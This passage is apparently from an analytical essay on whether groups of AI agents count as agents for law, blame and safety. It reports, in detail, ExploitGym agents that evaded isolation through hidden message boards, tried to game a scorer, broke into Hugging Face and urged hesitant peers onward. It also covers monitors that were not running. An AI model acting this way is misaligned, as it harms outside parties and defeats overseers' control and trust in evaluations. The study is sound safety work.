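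In Samuels's lawsuit against Lido DAO, it was hard to find anybody to answer for the DAO. A *Notice of Motion for Entry of Default Against Lido DAO*, posted on Lido's forum, asked the court to enter a default or let Samuels deliver the papers by other means. Some token holders eventually formed a company, Dolphin CL, to respond. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports that Dolphin claimed to appear only "with respect" to Lido. Pettit would regard this as a sign that the group had no authorised voice.

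Dolphin argued that Lido is "just autonomous software that runs without human management". In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this and described Lido as an entity run by people. The complaint alleged that Lido had more than 70 employees. According to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*, Chhabria relied on the rule that people can form a partnership without intending to. He found that Samuels had adequately alleged that some partnership existed, and left its "exact contours" for later. A court can therefore accept that a group exists before it knows who belongs to it, as with the seven committed instances and the three doubtful ones.

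The judge still had to decide whether the case could proceed against the four firms. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) explains that he relied chiefly on the argument that some of them had "meaningfully participated" in running Lido. He let the case proceed against three firms but not against Robot Ventures. Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* notes that Robot Ventures was the only one Samuels didn't accuse of taking an active part in management. The ruling thus used participation, which comes in degrees, to separate partners from people who merely own tokens.

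It is hard to tell from the outside how much participation makes someone liable. Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, complained that even posting in a forum might now be enough. The outcome for Robot Ventures suggests that buying tokens is not enough, but the ruling doesn't establish what more is needed. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises a further worry that somebody who buys tokens later could become liable for the group's old debts.

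At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court has found only that Lido may be a partnership. As of June 2026, the latest story on Law360's page on the lawsuit, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023), was from January 2025, when a law firm asked to help lead the case. As far as public reports show, the court still hasn't decided whether Lido is a partnership.

### The algorithmic corporation

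A group can avoid much of this uncertainty by registering. Wyoming and Tennessee have statutes that recognise DAOs. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar legal form for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. People whose identities are on record would own it, and AI agents would run it.

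The A-corp would act through a digital certificate. The first AI manager would receive a secret key, and only acts that carry a valid certificate would count as the A-corp's. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, for instance to inspect a network's settings without changing them, or to spend up to $100. A bank would check each permission against a public registry, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine, so it wouldn't need to know whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's.

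In the case of Claude and its seventeen copies, investigators could follow the chain of permissions back to one A-corp and its human owner. An ordinary company isn't always liable when an employee acts far outside the job, but the A-corp couldn't use that defence. The law would recognise no AI agent apart from the A-corp, so anything done with its certificate would be its own act.

Arbel and colleagues also make the bolder prediction that A-corps will become coherent agents without anyone having to identify the goals of the AIs inside them. They reason that an AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals. If the A-corp holds these, a manager who shares the key with an agent that has other goals may lose everything. Suppose one instance wants to book a user's flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it has reason to let the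 second arrange a car to the airport but not buy the plane ticket.

Managers will sometimes misjudge one another. Arbel and colleagues expect selection to correct this, because an A-corp whose managers work against each other will waste its money, lose access to computing power and close. Those that survive will tend to pursue consistent goals and will respond sensibly when a court takes away their money.

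This may not work reliably, because selection eliminates A-corps that run out of money, which aren't necessarily the incoherent ones. Human companies whose departments work against one another can survive for decades if something they sell is profitable enough. Selection also takes time, and an A-corp might cause a catastrophe before it goes bankrupt, which is one of the objections that Arbel and colleagues list.

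Limited liability weakens the incentives too. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 could save $20,000 by skipping a safety check, at a 10% risk of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, five times the saving. But the A-corp would have only $70,000 to lose, so its expected loss is $7,000 and it gains by skipping the check. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They would let courts reach the owners' own money in some cases, such as when an A-corp has too little capital, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

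Agents that want to avoid detection also have reason to work without a certificate, and some of their customers will prefer not to ask for one. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public. By contrast, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because he thinks they would be most useful to criminals.

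Even a coherent A-corp might not be a group agent, since it may be only a front for the instance that holds the key. This doesn't matter to Arbel and colleagues, because a fine would still reduce the resources of whichever AI is in charge.

### One group, several answers

In several of these cases, a group is one thing for one legal purpose and several things for another.

| Group | One thing when we ask | Several things when we ask |
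|---|---|---|
| A modern partnership | who owns the shop | who pays income tax on the profit |
| A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary | whether they can conspire with each other | which of them owes a supplier money |
| The teams acting through NFL Properties | who granted Reebok's licence | whether competitors made an agreement |
| Boyle's gang | whether there was an enterprise | who is guilty |

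These answers are consistent because each belongs to a rule with its own aim. Section 1 protects competition, so courts count the decision-makers who might have competed. The common enterprise rule helps defrauded customers get their money back, so courts look at who shares funds and control. The judgments don't settle whether, apart from any such aim, the football league is really one thing.

Legal lines don't track agency in general either. Anyone can register a company with no staff, plan or activity, and it is still a legal person. A stage 5 group has a strong claim to be an agent but no legal status. Courts do look for signs of agency, such as a common purpose in *Boyle* or a single centre of decision-making in *Copperweld*, but only for the one or two signs that the rule at hand requires. We therefore can't infer whether an AI collective is an agent from whether a court has let somebody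 sue it.

The A-corp proposal is the exception because it depends on agency. A fine can compensate a victim whatever the A-corp is like inside, but it can deter future harm only if something in the A-corp acts to keep its money. Registration can't guarantee that, since an A-corp whose managers were looting it would be as much a legal person as a well-run one, at least until the money ran out.

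## Can a borderline collective have goals, be responsible or be misaligned?

A fine deters an organisation only if something in it acts to keep its money, and other claims about groups may also depend on agency. People seem to assume that a collective is an agent when they say that it wants something, is to blame or is misaligned (pursuing aims that people would reject). If these claims do require agency, all three are unsettled whenever the collective is a borderline agent. An incident in July 2026 lets us test them on a real case.

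### A group that nobody set up

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent gets a program with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave notes for one another. Within days they were working together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

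Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

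Most of the agents on the board had a similar problem. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and the agents with impossible tasks wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from data held at Hugging Face.

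They also divided the work. The board's founder, PHASEONE10841, passed its notes to an agent that arrived about ten hours later with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often delegated parts to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that originated with the successor. Other agents led the attack. Members could declare a hold on shared resources or veto a proposal.

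Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, though by then the attack had also found little about the scorer. The board remained, and a later wave of agents found it and adopted at least one of its conventions, a way of signing messages to prove who wrote them.

Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They caught these agents making mistakes and warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well coordinated the group was. The message counts are therefore more reliable than any claim about motives.

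### One goal or many similar ones?

It is natural to say that the group wanted to fool the scorer, and this predicts things like which discoveries the agents would find exciting and which projects they would drop. The same AI readers also classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications closely.

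| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

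Ninety-seven agents that each want to know about the scorer will behave much like one large agent that wants to know about it. We can therefore predict their behavior by attributing the goal to the group, whether or not the group has it. To test whether it does, we need cases where a member's own interest conflicts with the group's supposed goal.

There were such cases. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the task but would give the others information. In one exchange, a member told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". A group goal would explain this, but so would a small amount of concern for others. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing its own task, and its experiment would raise the chances of n other agents by q each. If it cares about another agent's success w times as much as its own, it will volunteer when

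n × q × w > p

If 300 others would each gain 0.01, the left side is 3w. An agent that still has a 60% chance of passing will volunteer only if w is above 0.2. An agent that thinks it has a 5% chance will volunteer if w is above about 0.017.

The agents' behaviour fits this pattern. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and several of those who agreed believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent about to submit its answer dropped an experiment because it judged the risk to its own result too high. The volunteering is therefore good evidence that many members cared somewhat about their peers, as Betty cares about Anna, but weak evidence that the group itself had a goal.

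The way members handled conflicts is better evidence. One team had prepared a shared file that only its owner, a single agent, was supposed to write to. When the file vanished and the owner didn't respond, another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because of that rule. It looked up what an earlier agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later returned and thanked it. Here a group rule guided a member against its first impulse.

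Other episodes were less orderly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and some agents ignored others' requests to pause. An outsider also couldn't have made a deal with the group, because no member could commit the rest to it. On Pettit's test, this counts heavily against the group being an agent.

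The evidence suggests that the members had similar aims, divided the work and built a memory that outlasted many of them. There is evidence of a common decision procedure only for particular projects. The group seems to have been borderline, closer to the ten instances at stage 3 than to those at stage 5, but with a shared memory like that of stage 4.

### When talk of group goals misleads

We can say that a borderline collective has a goal without deciding whether it is an agent, if we mean only that describing it this way lets us predict what its members do together. The description becomes misleading if we rely on it where a real group goal and a set of similar individual goals would lead to different behaviour.

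One such circumstance is new information. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. If somebody had convinced them of this on 10 July, a swarm that wanted to break into Hugging Face for its own sake would have carried on with the attack. If each member wanted to pass its own task, most would probably have submitted their flags and finished. The second prediction is more plausible, because the attack seems to have been a means to an end.

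A group's goals can also survive a change of members. A company that wants to expand will usually still want to after its staff have changed, and we can plan accordingly. When the runs of the swarm's coordinators ended on 12 July, the remaining members didn't rebuild the attack at its former scale. This isn't decisive evidence, since the swarm also lost many ordinary members at the same time, but its goal probably didn't survive the change as a company's would.

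Attributing a goal to a group also suggests that all its members share it, which may not be true. OpenAI found agents that read the board, judged that the others were doing something unethical and left. Someone who attributes the attack to "the agents" will overlook the ones that left, although we would need to study them to learn why the others joined.

### Who is to blame?

Blame requires more of a collective than prediction does. On List's account, only a moral agent, which can judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgment, can deserve blame. Before blaming a collective, we therefore have to establish both that it is an agent and that it is a moral agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes three recurring defences of collective agency. They don't all apply equally well to a borderline group. One, associated with the philosopher Peter French,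 appeals to features of the collective itself. Another appeals to solidarity and shared intentions, and the third to the benefits that individuals get from membership.

French's approach works best for groups with established ways of making decisions, so whether it applies to the July group is doubtful. Solidarity is easier to find, since members often called one another peers, but this may be a reason to blame the members for supporting one another, rather than to blame a group over and above them. The argument from benefits has some force because members could use one another's notes, discoveries and tools, though OpenAI reports that none of this improved their scores. But the argument also supports holding OpenAI responsible, since the company ran the agents for its own purposes.

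Blaming individual members is also difficult. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on, while others in a similar position refused, so refusing was possible. Still, whether a language model deserves blame is controversial, and singling out one instance would explain little. PHASEONE10841 founded the main board without knowing that another already existed, and if it had never run, some other instance would probably have done the same. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, so it is more useful to ask what in that model's training produced the behaviour. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to collaborate.

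The case against the company needs no theory of group agency. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
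- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found that they had also compromised it. The leaders in charge didn't realise how significant the message board was, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI uses monitors to read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI thinks the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. We can hold OpenAI responsible for these omissions whether the group was one agent, 1,200 agents or something in between.

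### Gaps and scapegoats

A responsibility gap arises when something goes seriously wrong but nobody qualifies for blame. Borderline groups can produce an unusual version of this. Suppose the ten instances at stage 4 delete a customer's records because they misapply their plan, and assume for the sake of argument that both instances and groups can deserve blame. On one admissible definition of "group agent", the ten form an agent and the group is at fault. On another, they don't, and the instances that deleted the records are at fault.

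A supervaluationist can then say that somebody other than the developer is to blame, because this is true on both definitions. But the two definitions pick out different culprits, so no one in particular is definitely to blame, and there is no fact about who the culprit is.

If neither instances nor groups can deserve blame, only people can, and they may have done nothing wrong. A developer might have tested the ten instances carefully, monitored them and stopped them at the first sign of trouble. The harm would then be an accident with no one to blame, as many accidents are, and liability law could still settle who should pay. This gap in responsibility is worrying mainly when a developer could have prevented the harm and uses the group's apparent independence as an excuse.

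A borderline group can become a scapegoat. "The swarm did it" sounds like an explanation, and it is hard to refute when nobody can say whether the swarm was an agent. OpenAI describes the July events as showing that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This is true, but people are also responsible for what they negligently allow, as a zookeeper is when he leaves a cage open and the tiger escapes. To OpenAI's credit, it also described in detail the warnings it missed.

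### Blame in proportion to agency

If agency comes in degrees, perhaps blame should too. Similarly, we already consider a ten-year-old less to blame for breaking a window than an adult would be, and parents are responsible for less of what their child does as the child grows up. On this model, a collective that is 0.3 of an agent would bear 30% of the blame and its developer the other 70%.

One problem is how to justify the 0.3, since the ranking of collectives A, B and C changed whenever the weights did. But even an agreed number would give developers a bad incentive. Suppose a collective causes $1 million of damage and its developer pays in proportion to the developer's share of the blame. If the collective scores 0.3, the developer owes $700,000. If the developer adds a lasting plan and a voting rule that raise the score to 0.8, the developer owes only $200,000. The collective has no money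 of its own, so the victim loses the remaining $800,000.

A developer who gives a collective more independence has arguably taken on more responsibility for what it does. Parents and grown children are different, because a developer can design a collective to become independent in order to escape responsibility for it, and the collective, unlike a grown child, can't answer for what it does.

The proportional view also treats blame as a fixed quantity to be divided. If two people push a car off a cliff, each may be fully to blame, and finding that a third person helped doesn't make the first two less to blame. So someone who thinks a borderline group deserves some blame can still blame the developer just as much.

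Degrees matter more when they measure control over the particular harm. An instance that knew about the deletion and could have stopped it is more implicated than one that was working elsewhere. A developer who ignored three warnings is more to blame than one who ignored none. We can assess this control without deciding how much of an agent the group is.

"Responsible" can also describe a system that works as it should. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) uses the word for a system's capacity to stay in agreement with human values throughout its life, with metrics that let people verify this, and argues that checking each agent isn't enough. A power grid could be responsible in this sense, so this kind of responsibility doesn't require agency.

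### Aligned members, harmful whole

"Misaligned" has a similar double meaning. It can mean that an agent has the wrong goals, or that a system's behaviour departs from what people want. Only the first meaning presupposes an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention examples of both. One is the unintended group agent, or "super-agent", a possibility they trace to work that includes a 2025 publication by Lewis Hammond and others. Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that competition may lead individually rational AI agents to exhaust a shared resource. Fishing fleets can do the same to a fishery even when no one wants that result.

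*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with safety guidelines, set in an AI consultancy and an AI software team. The groups did better on the business goals but followed the guidelines less closely. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from the organisation.

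Earlier work found that, in some settings, teams of individually aligned, cooperative agents behave differently from the same model working alone, in ways that matter for safety. Well-intentioned groups of people can have similar trouble, as when nobody reports an emergency because everyone knows that others have seen it too. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) looked for a remedy in those settings, and its results suggest that agent teams can behave as we expect aligned individuals to if the members know the safety goals of the whole system and have the authority to pursue them.

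A group can also differ from its members without being worse. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups of three agents discussed each moral dilemma over several rounds and then reflected privately. Groups were more willing than single models to accept harm to a few people for the sake of many. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on which moral view the developers wanted the models to express.

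The order in which agents speak can affect a group's decision as much as their individual traits do. Suppose a risk officer and a fairness officer, both AI agents, review a loan application with a third colleague, and all three are instructed to accept the first speaker's view unless they find a clear breach of policy. If the case is close, the application will fail when the risk officer speaks first and may succeed when the fairness officer does. Each agent has followed its instructions, so there is no faulty member to replace.

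*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports large swings of this kind when the same roles speak in a different order, and concludes that "alignment does not compose". Its full title adds that safety doesn't depend on alignment, which goes too far because the behavior of individual agents still matters a great deal. OpenAI found that its research model's tendency to compromise outside systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.

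The evidence that aligned members can form a misaligned whole is also incomplete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that this can happen, but acknowledges that none of the studies it draws on showed that the members were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies also define alignment differently. In one, an agent counts as aligned if it keeps to its own default position, while another simply gives the agents a shared cooperative objective. So some of the groups may only have exposed flaws that their members already had.

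### Was the July group misaligned?

The July group was plainly misaligned in its behaviour, since the agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter. But it isn't an example of aligned members forming a misaligned whole, because OpenAI found that attempts to cheat had become more common during the model's training, and many agents were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

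The group did change how some members acted. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if it had received permission. Members sometimes restrained each other too. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

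Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part, but we can't infer from this how much the group contributed. Agents found the board mostly because they had impossible tasks and were already probing their surroundings. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Isolating the group's effect would require giving the same model the same tasks and budgets with and without a board, and comparing how often agents attacked outside systems.

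Working as a group clearly increased what the agents could do. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. This added capability is enough to make a collective dangerous, whether or not it has goals of its own.

Whether the misaligned thing is a group agent matters most when we choose a remedy. If a goal belongs to a group, blocking one route should lead the group to look for another. On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the shared service, which erased the first message board, and by 8 July agents had built new ones. The new agents had no notes from the old board, but they shared a model with the earlier agents, and that model had been partly trained while such a board existed. So although this looks like one adversary adapting, the flexibility seems to have come from the members,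 and dissolving the group would have left the cause of that flexibility in place.

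## How should a borderline collective be classified in practice?

A company that deploys the ten instances at stage 4 can't wait for philosophers to agree on what a group agent is. Before the work starts, it has to decide whether to test the ten together or one at a time. If they later delete a customer's records, somebody has to decide who is responsible. The company may have good reasons to treat the group as an agent when planning the tests but not when answering the customer, even though both decisions seem to depend on whether it is one.

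### Different answers to different questions

On the purpose-relative view, we should choose whichever classification suits the question we are asking. Ten AI programs working together could count as one unit when we monitor them, but as ten separate programs when we decide who is to blame. Courts do something similar when they treat a partnership as one owner of a shop but as several taxpayers.

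The view that classification can depend on purpose draws on several ideas in philosophy. Dennett at times suggested that agency consists in how well talk of goals predicts behaviour. If so, such talk may be worth using for one task and not for another. MacFarlane's view of vague words would likewise let two teams classify the same collective differently. Chai and Railton don't look for a canonical definition of an agent, because people have introduced the concept for various purposes and defined it accordingly.

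There is a parallel in medicine. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) recommends that doctors assume an unresponsive patient with a brain injury may feel pain, and give pain relief if there are signs of distress. But this assumption is meant to prevent suffering, and doctors shouldn't treat it as evidence that the patient will recover.

The main objection is that whether something is an agent is a matter of fact, not convenience. List, for example, thinks groups and AI systems can really have goals, whether or not it is useful to say so. Chai and Railton also stop short of treating agency as a mere convenience, because they think the capacities that make it up belong together: jointly, they let a system pursue a goal as circumstances change. A robot vacuum cleaner and a speck of dust in a draught may move across a room in similar ways, but only the vacuum's movements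 are organised around a task. If the ten instances are organised this way, they will look for another route when someone blocks the first, however the company has classified them.

The objection also matters in practice, because a company has an incentive to describe the same system as ten separate programs to avoid expensive joint tests, and as one independent agent to avoid liability when a customer sues.

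Defenders can reply that treating something as an agent is different from believing it is one. People who handle guns treat every gun as loaded, even though they know most aren't. Similarly, a company can monitor the ten as if they were one agent without claiming that they are. This weaker view avoids the objection and is enough for practical decisions. The purpose of a classification determines which facts matter and how sure of them we need to be, but it doesn't change the facts.

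### Weighing the two mistakes

We can make two mistakes about a borderline group. We can miss a group agent, or we can raise a false alarm by positing one that isn't there. On the precautionary view, we should require less evidence when missing an agent would cost more than a false alarm. If p is the probability that the group is an agent, we should treat it as one when

p × (cost of missing) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

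This is the same as requiring p to be above a certain bar:

p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of missing + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose p is 0.3 for the ten instances at stage 4. If they are an agent and nobody monitors them as a unit, a harmful joint plan may go unnoticed, so let the loss from a miss be 100. If they aren't an agent, monitoring them as a unit wastes some of the company's effort, so let the loss from a false alarm be 5.

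The stakes are very different if the company wants to shift blame from itself to the group. If we blame the group and it isn't an agent, the people who could have prevented the harm escape blame, a mistake weighted at 50. If we blame the company and the group is an agent, the company bears somewhat more than its share, a mistake weighted at 5.

| Treat the group as an agent for | Cost of missing | Cost of a false alarm | Bar | Comparison at p = 0.3 | Verdict |
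|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| monitoring | 100 | 5 | 5/105, about 5% | 30 against 3.5 | yes |
| shifting blame | 5 | 50 | 50/55, about 91% | 1.5 against 35 | no |

Someone who believes that agency is a fact can accept both verdicts, because both rest on the same probability that the group is an agent. The rule therefore lets classifications vary with purpose, as the purpose-relative view requires, without treating agency itself as a matter of convenience.

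Any value of p between 5% and 91% gives the same two verdicts here, so a rough estimate is enough. The costs can be rough too. With p at 0.3, monitoring would still be worthwhile if the cost of missing an agent fell from 100 to 12. Other decisions are more sensitive to p. Suppose one instance misbehaves and the company must decide whether to suspend all ten, with costs of 40 for missing an agent and 30 for a false alarm. Suspension is then worthwhile only if p is above about 43%, so engineers who put p at 0.3 and at 0.5 will disagree about whether to suspend.

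The rule probably understates the case for monitoring, because it counts the effort as wasted if the group is only an aggregate. But instances in an aggregate can also overwrite one another's work or repeat one another's errors. If joint monitoring costs 5 and prevents an average of 8 in such harm, then monitoring an aggregate has a net benefit of 3. The company should then monitor the ten together even if it is certain that they aren't an agent.

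### If there is no hidden fact

If epistemicists are right, p measures ordinary uncertainty about a fact that we can't discover. If there is no such fact, it is harder to say what p means. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) gives the example of someone who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. No further evidence will help. He now prefers another candidate and has to vote one way or the other.

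According to Williams, how confident we should be in a borderline claim depends on our theory of indeterminacy. If the claim is neither true nor false, we should have no confidence in it or its negation. If it is both true and false, we should be fully confident in both the claim and its negation. If it is true to some degree, our confidence should match that degree. To apply the rule, we have to replace 1 − p with our confidence that the group is not an agent.

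| "The ten are a group agent" is | Confidence that they are | Confidence that they aren't | Comparison for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| true or false, but we can't know which | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30 against 3.5 |
| neither true nor false | 0 | 0 | 0 against 0 |
| both true and false | 1 | 1 | 100 against 5 |
| true to degree 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30 against 3.5 |

The rule therefore gives no advice if the claim is neither true nor false, but it recommends monitoring on the other three theories.

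The theories also differ on how much a borderline case should count. Williams imagines a bower bird that values only blue things and can make either one clearly blue object or two borderline blue ones. Suppose each object counts only to the extent that it is true that it is blue, so the clearly blue one is worth 1. The two borderline objects are together worth 0 if borderline claims are untrue, and 2 if they are both true and false. If each is blue to degree 0.6, they are worth 1.2 and the bird should make them, but at degree 0.4 they are worth only 0.8 and it should make the clearly blue one. Likewise, a regulator who wants to limit the number of unsupervised group agents could count two borderline groups as none, two, or something in between.

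Williams also has an account that doesn't need a value for p. His *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) borrows a machine called the Cabinet from Peter van Inwagen. Alpha enters it, Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. Beforehand, he can spend $100 on a party or invest it so that Omega becomes rich. Investing is worth 100 to him if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't, while the party is worth 10 and −90. If the machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and the party −40, so he should invest. Because his survival is indeterminate instead, he has no chances to average over. One way of making "same person" precise favours investing, and another favours the party.

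On Williams's account, Alpha may do either, but he must then give the same answer in later cases of the same kind. Otherwise his choices could guarantee a loss. Suppose a company can pay $6,000 for a policy that pays $10,000 if its borderline group is an agent, and $6,000 for another that pays $10,000 if it isn't. Each purchase makes sense on one way of drawing the line, but a company that buys both spends $12,000 and gets back $10,000.

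This requirement conflicts with the purpose-relative view. The table below adds up the earlier costs for each combination of monitoring and blame.

| Policy | Cost if the ten are an agent | Cost if they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor them as a unit, blame the company | 5 | 5 |
| Monitor them as a unit, blame the group | 0 | 55 |
| Monitor them separately, blame the company | 105 | 0 |
| Monitor them separately, blame the group | 100 | 50 |

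If p is an ordinary probability of 0.3, the best policy is to monitor the ten as a unit and blame the company. Its loss is certain to be 5, while the next best policy has an expected loss of 31.5. But wherever we draw the line, some other policy has no loss. Williams permits only policies that are best on at least one way of drawing the line, so he would have to rule this one out. That is hard to accept, because the company would have to risk a loss of 55 or 105 to avoid a loss of 5.

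Williams doesn't claim that every kind of indeterminacy works like the Cabinet, and one of his other examples suggests a way to handle borderline collectives. Somebody who has promised the bower bird something blue can bring a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Williams thinks a moral person will bring the spoon, because it clearly keeps the promise. Similarly, joint testing fulfils a duty to test group agents as a whole, wherever we draw the line for group agency. If the duty didn't apply, the company has wasted money but done nothing wrong. This approach works less well for blame, since it would be unfair to blame a careful company for what an independent agent did.

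Philosophers also disagree about whether Alpha has to stick to his decision. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* argues that no basic rule of rationality connects what we do at different times, and proposes alternatives to Williams's theory. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two accounts of when we may choose an option whose permissibility is indeterminate.

The company can avoid much of this dispute by asking whether the ten would follow a harmful joint plan that separate tests would miss, since the cost of 100 comes from such a plan. Whether they would is unknown but not indeterminate, so engineers can estimate the probability and use it as p. They can also ask whether companies take less care when they can blame their collectives. But no estimate of a borderline group's behaviour will settle whether the group itself deserves blame.

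### Birch's sentience candidates

Birch has developed a precautionary framework for the similar problem of how to treat beings that may or may not be sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pain and pleasure. One of his cases is Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after inflammation of her brain and spinal cord. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain her feeding tube. She later reported that she had been frightened and in pain, and had wondered why she didn't eat.

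Another case shows that we can take precautions before we have proof. In the 1980s surgeons often operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic. A trial led by K. J. S. Anand found that under light anaesthesia the babies' stress response was three to five times greater than adults'. As Anand's own review said, this didn't prove that the babies consciously felt pain, but in 1987 two American medical associations recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns.

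In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch proposes asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for us to design precautions. A system is an investigation priority if it doesn't meet this standard but further research could plausibly show that it does, and if people affect it in ways that might then call for precautions.

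We could sort collectives in the same way. At stages 4 and 5, the ten instances would be candidates for group agency, because their stored plan makes it a realistic possibility and gives us something definite to test. At stage 3, where they have agreed only to divide one task, they might be an investigation priority, and at stage 1 they would be neither a candidate nor a priority.

In Birch's framework, fairly weak evidence is enough to start a discussion about precautions, but not to justify drastic ones. People then have to decide which precautions are proportionate, using four tests:

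- whether the measure is permissible in principle;
- whether it is adequate to the risk;
- whether it is reasonably necessary;
- whether it is consistent with how we treat similar risks.

Birch also doubts that we can usually compare harms and benefits on a single scale, as the rule with p requires. His example is a proposed ban on research that could create suffering AI systems, which would mean weighing lost economic gains against the prevention of a new kind of suffering. When experts weigh such things, their own values can decide the outcome without anybody noticing. Birch thinks this happened when British advisers recommended closing schools in March 2020, because they implicitly judged that the harm to children mattered less than the harm to people at risk from the virus. He suggests asking panels of ordinary citizens to debate such choices, with elected representatives free to reject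 their advice.

The same worry applies to the costs of 100 and 5. A developer who sets these numbers also determines the classification, so someone independent should at least check them.

The comparison with sentience has limits. Birch's precautions mainly protect the candidate, whereas precautions about group agency mostly protect others from it, so counting a collective as a candidate should justify testing and monitoring but never excuse its developer. Birch also relies on broad agreement about what makes something a candidate, even among scientists who disagree about sentience itself. People agree less about groups, since some philosophers deny that machines can be agents at all.

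### Singapore's guidance on groups of agents

Official guidance can require joint testing without settling what a group agent is. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) does this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 and updated in May. It defines agentic AI systems as software systems that consist of "one or multiple AI agents" working individually or together. Under this definition, a chain of agents that pass on their results, a supervisor with specialists and a swarm each count as one system. This classification depends on how a company deploys the agents and doesn't show whether they share a goal.

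IMDA argues for looking at the whole system because agents can behave together in ways that nobody could predict by testing each one separately. For example, a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly may conflict with a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount, even if each passes its own test. IMDA also lists complexity, such as several agents making decisions collectively, among the factors that make harm more likely. It acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents bring new kinds of risk.

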